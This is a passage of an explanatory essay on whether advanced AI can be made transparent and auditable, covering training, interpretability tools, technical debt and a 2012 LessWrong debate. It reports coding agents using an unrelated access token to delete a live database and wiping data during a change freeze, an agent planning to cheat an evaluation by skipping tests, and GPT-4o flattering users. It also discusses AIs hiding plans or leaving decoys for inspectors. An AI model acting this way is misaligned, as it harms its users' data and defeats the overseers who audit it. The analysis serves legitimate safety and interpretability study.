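# Will Advanced AI Be Built to Be Transparent and Easy to Audit?

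## What there is to inspect in an AI system

Transparency in artificial intelligence is the degree to which people can look inside an AI system and understand why it behaves as it does. Programmers can usually read ordinary software because other programmers wrote its instructions. The behaviour of today's leading AI systems comes mostly from an automated training process, which produces a large set of numbers that nobody wrote and hardly anyone can read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists as one obstacle to managing AI risk the fact that models' inner workings "remain poorly understood". In March 2012, commenters on the forum LessWrong were already arguing about whether developers would build advanced AI that people can inspect. The answer depends partly on which part of the system one wants to inspect.

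### How a language model is made and run

Most of the systems at issue are large language models or products built around them. A developer starts with code and data. The code defines a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights or more. During pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples. Whenever its prediction of the next bit of text is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

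Post-training makes the raw model useful. The developer trains it further on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which outputs that people prefer, or that pass an automatic check, receive a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar outputs more likely. Engineers can reward cautious behaviour or put a rule such as "ask before deleting anything" in the model's instructions, but they don't write the rule into the weights, which training sets to whatever values scored well.

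The finished model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It takes in the text so far as lists of numbers. Each layer transforms these numbers using its weights, and a mechanism called attention lets the model draw on the earlier words that matter most at that point. The last layer produces a score for every possible next token. The software uses these scores to pick one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A developer could record every step of this arithmetic, but it is hard to explain what the steps represent. In networks that process images, for example, early layers may learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects, but training does not label what each part of the network detects.

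Many recent models also write at length before they answer. Developers train these reasoning models to work through intermediate steps in text, called the chain of thought. The Safety Report gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without such training immediately answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before choosing correctly. This helps human observers because the steps are in plain language. But the steps are still only output, and every token in them comes from the same hard-to-read layers. A model with recurrent depth, an architecture that passes information through some layers more than once before the next token, does more of its computation before any word appears.

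Developers then connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, using ordinary code called scaffolding. A model that uses these tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision is called an AI agent.

### One deletion, five things to inspect

An incident on 24 April 2026 shows what an investigator of an AI system has to work with. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. His post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described a coding agent doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, the copy of a system that engineers use for testing. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch, found an access token in a file unrelated to the job, and used the token to send one command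 to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. In nine seconds, the command deleted the live customer database and the backups stored with it.

An investigator who wants to know why an AI agent acted as it did could examine the software around the model, the logs of the agent's actions, the chain of thought, and the model's weights. How much of this she sees depends on the access that companies give to outsiders.

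The investigator will learn the most from the surrounding software. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab printed the command and explained why it worked. The agent used Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. On the company's website, customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion before it took effect. The agent's token also carried the widest permissions Railway offers. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited, but Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds and conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Because people wrote the permission rules, the investigator could settle this disagreement by reading or testing them. She would also find that the agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but that no code on Railway's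 side enforced such a rule.

She can inspect the logs next. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a full log should hold every input and output of the model and of each piece of scaffolding, with timestamps and version identifiers. With that she can reconstruct the order of events, from the job through the mismatch and the search for a token to the command. She also needs the agent's starting instructions to tell whether an action broke a rule. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that logs are also needed to detect agents that cheat on tests. She should act quickly, because logs may not be kept for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers terms under which they normally stored none.

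A list of actions doesn't show why deleting a database looked like a fix for a credentials problem. She would want to read the chain of thought from just before the command to find out. *Log analysis* says that intent often appears there before it shows in any action. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning included a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. They also warn that such reasoning does not always match the process that produces the action.

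Crane instead published the agent's answer when he asked it afterwards why it had made the deletion. It listed the rules it had broken and said it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that word suggests. The model generated it after the fact, in answer to a pointed question, and a merely plausible story could read the same. Fortune (2025) reported a similar episode at the coding platform Replit, where an agent wiped live data during a freeze on changes and then partly attributed its conduct to "panicking in response to empty queries". That explanation is not a finding about the agent's internals either.

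The investigator would have to examine the weights to learn why this model, given these instructions, made deletion a likely next step. With a copy of them and the original settings, she could rerun the episode, change a line of the prompt and see whether the command still appears. She could also try activation patching, which *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes. A researcher copies some internal values from a run that goes well into one that goes badly, and checks which ones restore the correct output. This identifies components that causally affect the output. It is harder to explain what those components do, since a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Sengupta and colleagues also judged that such tools did not yet scale to the most capable models.

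All of this assumes that someone gives her access. Anthropic holds the weights, Cursor controls its scaffolding, and Railway controls its servers. Crane had only his own files and what appeared on his screen. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he could not find out whether his data still existed anywhere. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the database. According to Abdelwahab, the company keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and the agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the customer's interface.

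### Transparent, debuggable, auditable

The case helps distinguish some terms that people use loosely. A transparent system is one whose relevant workings a competent person can inspect and understand. Sengupta and colleagues use the word in a weaker sense, to mean access to a model's architecture, training data or parameters, and a developer could grant all of that without anyone understanding the model. Debuggability is how easily a system's own developers can find and fix the causes of faults. Auditability is how easily someone other than the developer can check claims about the system using evidence they can obtain. Interpretability is research that examines a trained network's internals to try to explain what it computes.

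Railway could debug its deletion service. Within days, the company had identified the old pathway the agent used and given that pathway the same 48-hour delay as the website. But Crane could barely audit the service, and guessed from Railway's silence that the company either had lost the data for good or had no recovery plan.

Complete access does not guarantee that a developer can find the cause of a fault, either. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had the weights, the training data and its own records, all of which an outside investigator lacks. But according to Ezell and colleagues, the company could only hypothesize that several changes to training, each apparently an improvement by itself, may have combined to cause the problem.

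Publishing a model does not mean that anyone understands it, either. The Safety Report counts the makers of the language model Apertus among the few developers who are highly transparent about how they build their systems. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and then run, test and alter it, but they still have to wait for interpretability research to explain what it computes.

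An auditor can usefully test a model without understanding how it works. If a company claims that its agent never deletes live data without permission, she can set up a thousand mock databases and count the unauthorized deletions. Finding none would support the claim for situations like the ones she tested. The agent may still behave differently in other situations, which is the main reason researchers want to examine the model's internals.

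### Hubinger's three routes

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger restates three ways to get a transparent model. Developers can inspect a finished model with special tools, use training to push a model towards being transparent, or choose an architecture that is easier to understand from the outset. The last two are forms of transparency by design, because the developer acts before the opaque system exists.

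*Transparency Trichotomy* describes the weak points of each approach in Hubinger's scheme. Inspection takes a lot of human labour. Researchers who studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, found that 28 of the 64 features in its first layer were Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle. People made these judgements, which covered only one layer of a fairly small network.

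Training a model to be transparent requires a score for transparency, and training raises that score whether or not the model becomes more transparent. Hubinger gives the example of a model that cares about gold coins, as far as the developers' tools suggest. If the developers train the model until the tools no longer detect this, it may have stopped caring about gold coins, or it may still care in a way the tools can't detect. He wants tools that stay accurate when models are trained against them, and in 2022 he considered progress towards such tools "essentially nonexistent".

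A readable architecture can become unreadable as it grows. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, is easy to follow with five variables but practically impossible to follow with five million. The names of components can also be misleading. MuZero, a game-playing system, has a component called a value network, but nothing in its training guarantees that this component only calculates how good a position is. *Transparency Trichotomy* also describes an experiment in which an evolutionary process designed an electronic circuit. One logic gate was connected to nothing, yet the circuit did not work without it, because the design relied on physical interactions that no circuit diagram would show. Hubinger expects architecture to play an important part but not to be enough.

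Hubinger asks for so much because he distinguishes between understanding some things about a model, which he calls best-case transparency, and understanding everything that matters, which he calls worst-case transparency. A researcher may be able to explain what one component does. But to show that no part of the model would ever delete data without permission, she has to make a claim about the whole model. Most of the research he surveyed aimed at best-case transparency, though he thinks safety mainly needs worst-case transparency.

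A commenter on *Transparency Trichotomy* objected that nobody knows what "understanding a model" means well enough to train models towards it. For example, researchers might correctly identify a network's low-level filters and still fail to notice that the filters combine to carry out a search.

Legibility also depends on who is reading and at what level of description. A web programmer can easily read her own script and may know nothing about the transistors that run it. In the PocketOS case, "the token had account-wide permissions" is a good explanation for Railway's engineers but useless to someone at Anthropic who wants to know why the model went looking for a token. Transparency is still a meaningful idea, but anyone who calls a system transparent has to say for whom and for answering which question. The engineers who build a system usually want to know what went wrong and what they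 have to change.

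## The argument that developers must be able to debug what they build

Developers have a selfish reason to build AI they can understand. Complicated programs rarely work the first time, and they are hard to fix if you don't understand them. The makers of an advanced AI may have to keep it understandable just to get it working, in which case no law would be needed to make them do so.

### The exchange of March 2012

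A LessWrong commenter made this argument under *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, a March 2012 post by a user called XiXiDu. The post argued against donating to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risk that an AI would redesign itself, rapidly reach superhuman intelligence and take over the world. XiXiDu split that scenario into premises that all had to be true and attacked them one at a time. One premise was that the AI could gather resources without its creators noticing.

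XiXiDu found it implausible that an AI could keep a plan secret from its creators, because it would have to be opaque to them yet comprehensible to itself. To improve itself safely, an AI would have to predict how its redesigned version would act, or it couldn't be sure that version would keep its goals. But its creators could use the same method of prediction on the AI. XiXiDu wrote that "lying is no option if your algorithms are open to inspection," and that no company or army would build such a machine and then let it run without checking its plans.

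A commenter called gwern thought this naive. Another, asr, defended XiXiDu by asking what sort of program the developers would write. asr granted that nobody can reliably understand every possible program, whether by reading its code or by watching it run, but argued that the developers of a large, complicated AI would presumably "design it to be easy to debug", since they would otherwise have little chance of getting it to work. XiXiDu replied that asr had made the point more clearly than the post had. Another commenter agreed that people could write such code in theory, but predicted that in practice they would "write code the usual way", in a hurry and with notes to fix things later.

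The argument has three premises. A complex system works only if its developers can find its faults. To find those faults, the developers must be able to read its internals. Whatever the developers can read, an overseer such as a safety team or an auditor can read too. asr needs to show only that systems will be debuggable, but XiXiDu's conclusion that an AI could not hide a plan also depends on the third premise.

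The claim that developers must be able to find faults is close to true for ordinary software. But the commenter who expected code written "the usual way" also observed that when a large program breaks badly, rewriting it from scratch is usually easier than finding the fault. So developers can sometimes get a working system without learning what was wrong with the broken one.

The claim also covers fewer faults than XiXiDu's argument needs. Developers have to fix whatever stops a program from doing its job, because they and their customers will notice, but they can leave other faults alone. An AI with a secret plan would presumably do its job well until it acted on the plan, so the need for a working product gives nobody a reason to look for it.

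### When the author wants to mislead the reader

gwern's main objection concerned the overseer. Someone can have all of a program's source code and still miss what it does. One of gwern's examples was the Underhanded C Contest, a competition for programmers who use the language C. The organizers ask for code that looks clear and innocent but secretly does something else, such as miscounting votes or leaking information to an eavesdropper. A good entry passes inspection by other programmers. Its author understands it perfectly and could debug it in minutes, while an auditor with every line in front of her would approve it. Debuggability does not bring auditability with it when the author is trying to deceive.

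gwern's other example was *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the instructions that a machine runs. Thompson showed that someone could tamper with a compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it translates a particular important program. The tampered compiler also recognizes its own source code and slips the same tampering into every new copy of itself. An auditor could then read all the source code, including the compiler's, and find nothing wrong, although the program on her machine has a back door. gwern added that an AI might leave a decoy for the inspectors and keep its real code elsewhere.

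asr had a technical answer to some of this. Programmers were close to producing compilers and operating-system kernels with mathematical proofs of correctness. With those, developers could run an AI in a sealed environment and check that its data structures held what they ought to hold.

Another objection was that asr had assumed the wrong author, since the AI might write the code itself and could make it misleading. The reply was that this hardly mattered, because the supervising programmers could bypass the AI's code and inspect the "motivations", "goals" and "planning" data structures inside the AI. That would work if, for example, a programmer had defined a list called "goals" and written everything else so that only this list determined what the program pursued. An overseer could then read the list to learn what the program was after. The reply assumes that an advanced AI would have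 such a list.

gwern also doubted that having an algorithm means knowing what it will do. The owner of a chess program has all its code and still has to run it to find out its next move. XiXiDu answered that people could use whatever technique the AI used, and that taking over the world would in any case require a huge number of actions, which people would see. gwern agreed that they would see them, but perhaps too late to do anything about it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed nine seconds.

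### Repair without diagnosis

The dispute over misleading source code rested on the assumption that an AI's behaviour would be written in its source code, but a neural network's behaviour depends on its weights instead. Another LessWrong post, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, set out a "common view" that many of the most useful methods in AI are among the least transparent. Systems built on logical rules are usually easier to read than statistical ones, but developers use the statistical ones more. In a comment on the post, one reader equated transparency with being able to write valid proofs about how a system behaves. By that standard, the reader thought, even the best tool for training neural networks would produce black boxes unless it also supplied a formal model of the network.

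A single step of training shows how developers can improve such a system without reading it. Suppose a language model receives the words "The capital of Australia is". It gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.60 and the correct answer, "Canberra", only 0.10. The training software first converts this into a measure of error called the loss. The usual choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word:

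loss = −ln(0.10) ≈ 2.30

A model that was certain of the right answer would have a loss of zero. Next, the software calculates for each weight how the loss would change if that weight alone increased very slightly. This rate of change is the weight's gradient. The software then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

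The learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. If it is 0.01, a weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 0.8 becomes 0.492. The software adjusts billions of other weights in a similar way at the same time. When the model next receives the sentence, it may give "Canberra" a probability of 0.12, and the loss drops to about 2.12. After enough steps, the model gives the right answer. Real training averages the loss over many pieces of text at once but adjusts the weights in the same way.

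The model now works better, but nobody knows what was wrong with it. It may have treated "capital" as if it meant "largest city", or "Sydney" may have appeared near "Australia" more often in its training data. The software calculated how much each weight contributed to the error, but the result was a list of billions of slopes. These determine which way to adjust each weight and do not explain what mistake the weights produced together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

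Debugging ordinary software is different. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to. If the app mistakenly included the delivery fee when calculating a 10 percent tip, a programmer could trace the figure on the screen to the line that computes it and remove the fee from the calculation. She would then know why the error happened and which orders it affected.

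Suppose the delivery company also has a chatbot, built on a language model, that sometimes quotes customers the wrong tip. No single line of code computes the answer, so the developer can't look there for the mistake. Instead, she collects conversations in which the chatbot got it wrong, trains the model on corrected versions and tests it on a thousand new questions. If wrong answers fall from 80 to 3, she has a better product, but she still doesn't know what caused the original errors, whether the remaining 3 have the same cause, or what else the extra training changed.

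asr was right that developers need some way of turning a failing system into a working one. Training gives them a way that does not require them to understand either system. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells its models to businesses, and he writes that when a model summarizes a financial document, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it chooses the words it does. If a company had to understand its product to make it work, he could not have written that sentence.

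Training also offers a way around XiXiDu's dilemma. An AI could improve itself by training a successor, as people train models now, without the AI or its makers having to understand the result. XiXiDu's point about goals would still apply, because an AI that trained its successor blindly could not be sure that the successor would share its aims. Its own developers had the same problem with it. A cautious AI might therefore decide not to train a successor. But if an AI did improve itself this way, that would not show that anyone could understand how it works.

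### AlphaGo's readable half

Some systems, such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, combine a part that people can follow with a part that they can't. AlphaGo looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies. Go has too many possible continuations to examine them all, so AlphaGo uses neural networks to suggest promising moves and to estimate who is winning in the positions it reaches. It favours moves that lead to positions with good estimates.

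Anyone who plays Go can follow the search, because each branch is a sequence of positions on the board. But the estimate is a number that depends on weights adjusted over a huge number of games, and nobody can trace it back to particular games or state it as a rule.

A developer who wants to know why AlphaGo lost a game can go through its search tree. She might find that the program chose the losing move because its network gave the resulting position a 70 percent chance of victory. If the search never examined the opponent's best reply, she can change how it picks branches and understand exactly what she changed. But if the search examined that reply and the network misjudged the position after it, she can only locate the error. She would train the network on more positions of that kind to correct it, without knowing why the network had misjudged this one.

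Asking AlphaGo for an explanation wouldn't help her much either. A programmer could easily make it display a few lines of play that end well for Black as the reason for its high estimate, and these might convince her. But the program would have picked those lines because they agreed with the estimate, and she would learn very little from them about how the network arrived at it. Nor could she solve the problem by relying on the search alone. If the developers shifted more of AlphaGo's computing time to the search and used the network less, it would play worse, because the unreadable network supplies much of its skill.

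### Why good performance does not bring a readable design

Even if clear designs are often good ones, training does not select for clarity itself. It keeps changes that lower the loss, so a tangled mechanism scores as highly as a clear one that predicts equally well. Engineers prefer designs they can explain, partly because they have to work on them later, but that reason does not apply to a training algorithm. Biological evolution also has no penalty for organs that are hard to understand. In the 2012 thread, gwern mentioned the evolved circuit that stops working if someone removes a part connected to nothing.

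Adding a reward for clarity would not necessarily help. Training moves in small steps, and each step generally has to improve the score. There may be a far clearer design that no series of small improvements leads to, because the intermediate versions perform worse than the starting point. A human engineer can discard a working draft and start again with a better plan, but each step of gradient-based training depends only on the slope at the current position.

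The tangle can even be useful in large language models. When Anthropic's researchers examined individual neurons, the simple processing units in a network, they could immediately interpret a few, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Amodei says that mixing concepts lets a model express more of them than it has neurons, and so learn more. Anthropic's researchers call this superposition.

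For example, suppose a tiny network has two neurons to represent three concepts: cars, cats and cheese. Training could give each concept its own pattern of activity across the two neurons, so that cars are (1, 0), cats are (−0.5, 0.87) and cheese is (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these patterns are 120 degrees apart. To detect a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the concept's pattern and adds the results. When the text is about cars, the score for cars is 1, and the scores for cats and cheese are both −0.5. If the network then discards negative scores, only the score for cars remains.

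So two neurons can represent three concepts, as long as the concepts rarely appear together. When cars and cats both appear, each scores only 0.5. A researcher who watches only the second neuron will see its activation rise for cats, fall for cheese and stay the same for cars, and she will have trouble naming it. A network that reserved a neuron for each concept would be easier to read but would hold fewer concepts.

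Some parts of a network can still be easy to understand. Early work on image networks found a car detector that responds to wheels beneath the body of a car, much as a person might have designed it. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected another type of network by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Nobody had trained these networks to have a clear structure, and a developer can't count on finding one in the part that has gone wrong.

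### Why developers would still like to look inside

The word "must" is the weakness in asr's argument, because developers can build working models without being able to read them. They would still gain a good deal if they could, and Amodei's essay is largely about those benefits.

Amodei worries most about behaviour that tests may miss. A developer can question a model and watch what it does, but this is poor evidence of whether it deceives people. He compares it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may be of some use but which nobody would rely on. Barez and colleagues likewise judge that standard behavioural measures, such as training on human feedback and red-teaming (where testers try to provoke bad behaviour), are inadequate against sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim.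 Examining the model's internals might reveal that aim before the model acts on it.

Amodei also gives more practical reasons. Developers can discover a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, only by trying it or waiting for someone else to. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block whole classes of jailbreaks. Some customers avoid using AI models for high-stakes work because no one can put firm limits on the models' errors, and lenders can't use them for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. Amodei says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations.

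These incentives are real but weaker than the one asr had in mind. A programmer whose code won't run has to find the bug right away, but a company whose model runs well, apart from some risk that nobody can measure, can put off interpretability until after the next release. Amodei complains that interpretability gets less attention than new models. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, which he would hardly need to do if their products depended on it.

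### What the tools can find and fix

The starting point for much recent work is a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which researchers use to undo superposition. They run text through a model and record the activity of the neurons at some layer as a list of numbers, x. They then train a second, simpler network to rebuild x from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

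Each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that pattern. Training penalizes errors in rebuilding x and, in a common version, also penalizes the total of the strengths, so that most of them are zero for any given text. In the example with cars, cats and cheese, a successful dictionary would contain the three arrows, and a text about cats would activate just one of them. Researchers call these patterns features. They work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most, or have another AI model do so.

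Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Amodei describes as a medium-sized model. They included "genres of music that express discontent" and hedging or hesitating. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million would be about 3 percent of the total at best. The share of faults that a developer can debug need not be the same. The missing features are probably the rarer ones, since a concept that seldom comes up gives the autoencoder few examples to learn from. Ordinary tests are also likely to miss faults that appear only in rare situations, so the two methods may miss some of the same faults.

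The next step is to trace how features affect one another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates and triggers one for Texas. The Texas feature combines with the one for "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers call such a chain a circuit, and tracing it is the closest thing yet to stepping through a program line by line. If the model had answered "Houston", a developer could check whether the Texas feature had activated and the error came later, in choosing the city. But when Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a small number of circuits through a largely manual process, and he expected there to be millions.

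Developers can also change a feature once they have found it. Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes and that the researchers had labelled it correctly. But changing a feature is a rather imprecise way to repair a model. A developer who weakened a feature for flattery would want to know what else it affects, perhaps including ordinary politeness.

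Anthropic has also run a test closer to real debugging, in which one group deliberately trained a fault into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. According to Amodei, more than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is a fairer test than a demonstration of interesting features, because the teams had to find something they had not planted. But they knew there was a fault to find, and a fault trained in on purpose may be easier to isolate than one that emerged from many changes at once, as GPT-4o's flattery may have. The result also doesn't show that the tools were necessary, since teams could look for the fault by questioning the model.

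Sometimes it may be more practical to look for the cause in the training data. Barez and colleagues survey methods that estimate how much a given training example contributed to a model's output. In principle, a developer could measure this by removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the results. Doing this for billions of examples is infeasible, so the methods use approximations, and even these are limited by computing power and memory. When they work, they give the developer a piece of text she can read and correct.

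The same survey covers ways to edit particular facts in a model, steer its behaviour and monitor its internal activity. It also lists problems with sparse autoencoders. Some features in the dictionary never activate and others are duplicates. Retraining from a different random starting point may also produce a different set of features, which is a drawback in a tool for finding the cause of a fault. Barez and colleagues warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. They consider it unclear whether today's methods can handle the serious failures that behavioural testing misses.

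Amodei was more hopeful. He would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That date is now close, and the survey still describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

Even if Anthropic meets its goal, developers would still have to repair models by training them. Amodei imagines developers working like doctors, who scan a patient, prescribe a drug and then scan again to see whether it is working, except that the drug is more training. The developer would know from the scan what to treat, which is more than she usually knows now, but the treatment would still adjust billions of weights in ways that nobody follows. She would also have to make sure that the training had fixed the problem and not just kept it from appearing on the scan,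 which is the danger in Hubinger's example of the gold coins.

asr's argument holds up better for the parts of an AI system that developers still produce as ordinary code, such as the training software, the scaffolding around the model and the checks on what an agent may do. Railway's engineers could correct their deletion service within days because they could read it. How readable such code remains depends a good deal on how much time its authors have to write it.

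## How deadlines and shortcuts make software hard to inspect

The commenter who predicted in 2012 that people would write AI "the usual way" was thinking of programmers two days from a deadline. Such programmers leave behind what software engineers call technical debt. Ward Cunningham introduced the term in 1992 for the work a team creates for itself later when it takes a shortcut to finish sooner. The shortcut is like a loan, which provides money now but must be repaid with interest.

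### What a shortcut costs

Suppose a hosting company wants to give its customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. Customers can delete data on the website or through the company's programming interface. A programmer could write a single deletion routine with the delay built in and use it for both methods, which would take her 30 hours. Or she could write the delay for one method and paste a copy into the other, which would take 10 hours. She chooses to paste the copy because the launch is on Friday.

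She has saved 20 hours. But anyone who later changes how deletion works has to make the change twice and test it twice, at a cost of, say, 2.5 extra hours. After n changes, the company's position is:

net saving = 20 − 2.5n hours

By the eighth change, the shortcut has lost as much time as it saved, and from the ninth onwards it has lost more. If the company scraps the product after three changes, the shortcut has saved 12.5 hours, so the programmer was right to take it.

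The extra time per change may also grow, because the two copies drift apart as different people edit them. If it starts at 2.5 hours and grows by half an hour with every change, the first five changes add 17.5 hours and the sixth brings the total to 22.5, at which point the shortcut no longer saves time overall.

The shortcut also makes the software harder to check. An auditor who reads the website's code will find the delay and may conclude that every deletion has one. She would be right if all deletions went through one routine. When the code has been copied, she has to know about every route, including one that somebody added last month without the delay. Railway had this kind of gap, whether or not a shortcut caused it. Its website delayed deletions, but the pathway that the PocketOS agent used did not.

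The programmer saves 20 hours by taking the shortcut just before the launch, when she needs them most, but whoever works on the code next year will have to spend extra hours on it. She doesn't consider the auditor's extra hours at all when she decides.

### What people drop when time runs out

IT practitioners cite deadlines far more often than any other cause of technical debt, according to *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (2021), which draws on a family of surveys. In *How Developers and Managers Define and Trade Productivity for Quality* (2021), over half of the respondents said they trade quality for productivity, many of them to meet deadlines. But respondents may blame deadlines for sloppiness that has other causes, so studies that measured the work itself are better evidence.

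*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviews 102 papers selected from 5,414 sources. Its main comparison uses company records and experiments, not questionnaires. Seven papers found that time pressure made development more efficient, two found that it increased efficiency up to a point and then reduced it, and two found that it made development less efficient. Nine papers found that time pressure lowered quality, and three found the opposite.

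A count like this weighs weak and strong results equally. One of the nine papers, on 31 company projects, found a link with defects that could easily be due to chance, and two of the three contrary results were weaker still. The individual findings also conflict. In an experiment on manual testing, people under time pressure each found fewer defects but more per hour. The experimenters calculated that several hurried testers could together find 71 percent more defects for the same total effort. At a telecom company, however, investigators named time pressure as the root cause of 40 percent of all defects and 70 percent of those in algorithms.

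Most of this research counts defects or hours, but a program can have few defects and still be impossible to follow. The work developers skip under pressure is better evidence of how readable their code will be. Kuutila and colleagues include a survey of 226 people in which 75 percent named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing code, more than named any other obstacle. In another survey, lack of time or budget was the most common reason for not writing down why a design was chosen. Developers interviewed for a third study said that under pressure they wrote fewer tests and largely ignored refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Customers may not notice these omissions for years, but an investigator trying to learn why the code is the way it is will notice on the first day that there is no record of the reasons.

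Shortcuts also multiply when each team protects its own budget. At another telecom company in the review, nobody would pay for a proper company-wide solution to a technical problem, so at least 12 teams each applied the same cheap patch.

Deadlines don't always damage code. Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia (2025), in *Racing Against the Clock*, studied eight open-source projects that release on a regular schedule, including Kubernetes and the programming language Go. They analyzed daily snapshots of the code, covering 371 releases, with SonarQube, a program that looks for known bad patterns and estimates how many minutes it would take to fix them. The estimate rose before more than half of the releases in some projects and stayed roughly level in others. Even the rises are not clear proof of haste, because a project that adds a lot of code before a release may raise the estimate simply by growing.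 These projects also know their release dates long in advance, unlike a company that moves a launch forward because a rival has announced one.

Edbert and colleagues also describe two experiments in which programmers did better work when unrealistic deadlines were more likely. A programmer who expects everyone to miss the deadline has less to gain from cutting corners to meet it.

Once a team has a lot of technical debt, it has less time to fix it. *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020) cites a study in which 43 developers reported on their work for ten months. They lost 23 percent of their time to technical debt, and it sometimes forced them to add more. *Code Red* (2022) compared files within 39 private codebases and found that developers took longer to resolve issues in code rated low-quality by a measure from the software firm CodeScene. But *Towards Measuring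 the Impact of Technical Debt on Lead Time* (2024) cites another study that found no meaningful correlation between violations of coding rules and the time taken to deliver a change. A manager deciding whether to delay a launch to clean up code therefore knows the launch date but has only a disputed estimate of how much time the debt will waste.

So the 2012 prediction describes ordinary commercial software fairly well. Some teams maintain their standards under a deadline, but a developer who wants to write readable code usually has to justify the time it takes.

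### Connections that nobody wrote down

Machine learning adds ways for a system to become hard to inspect even when each piece of code is tidy. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes them, drawing on experience at Google. The paper predates today's language models and concerns systems that made predictions from a list of input signals, such as a product's price or past sales.

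In ordinary software, a programmer can often change one part without affecting the rest. A trained model isn't divided into independent parts like this, because training sets the weight on each input based on all the other inputs. If someone corrects an error in the price data, the next training run may also change how much the model relies on past sales. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It also applies to training settings and methods of choosing data. The training changes behind GPT-4o's flattery may be an example.

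A model can also depend on data that its maintainers have forgotten. In one of the paper's examples, a shop moves to a new system of product numbers and, to ease the change, keeps both the old and new numbers as inputs to the model. The model goes on using the old ones for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions go wrong. That person could have searched all the shop's code for uses of the old numbers and still missed the model's reliance on them, because it was in the model's weights.

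Other systems can also come to depend on a model's output. Suppose a payments team builds a model that scores orders for fraud, and the shipping team finds the scores in a shared file and starts using them to decide which parcels need a signature. The payments team then retrains the model, and the new version gives lower scores. Fewer parcels now require a signature, and expensive ones start to go missing from doorsteps. Sculley and colleagues call the shipping team an undeclared consumer. They observe that engineers will use the most convenient signal at hand unless something stops them, "especially when working against deadline pressures". An auditor who examined only the fraud model would not learn that its scores also determined which parcels needed a signature.

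The paper estimates that perhaps 5 percent of the code in a mature machine-learning system does the learning, while the rest moves data in and out. That other code accumulates experiments that people tried once and never removed. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code started running again.

Some of this has dated, because the developer of a large language model doesn't choose its inputs one by one, as the builder of a fraud detector does. But she still has programs that gather and filter the training text, programs that score the model's answers, and many settings. Other programs, and now other models, act on her model's output.

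### Who pays for software that others can check

Some programmers do write software that strangers can inspect, and usually somebody outside the project has required it or paid for it.

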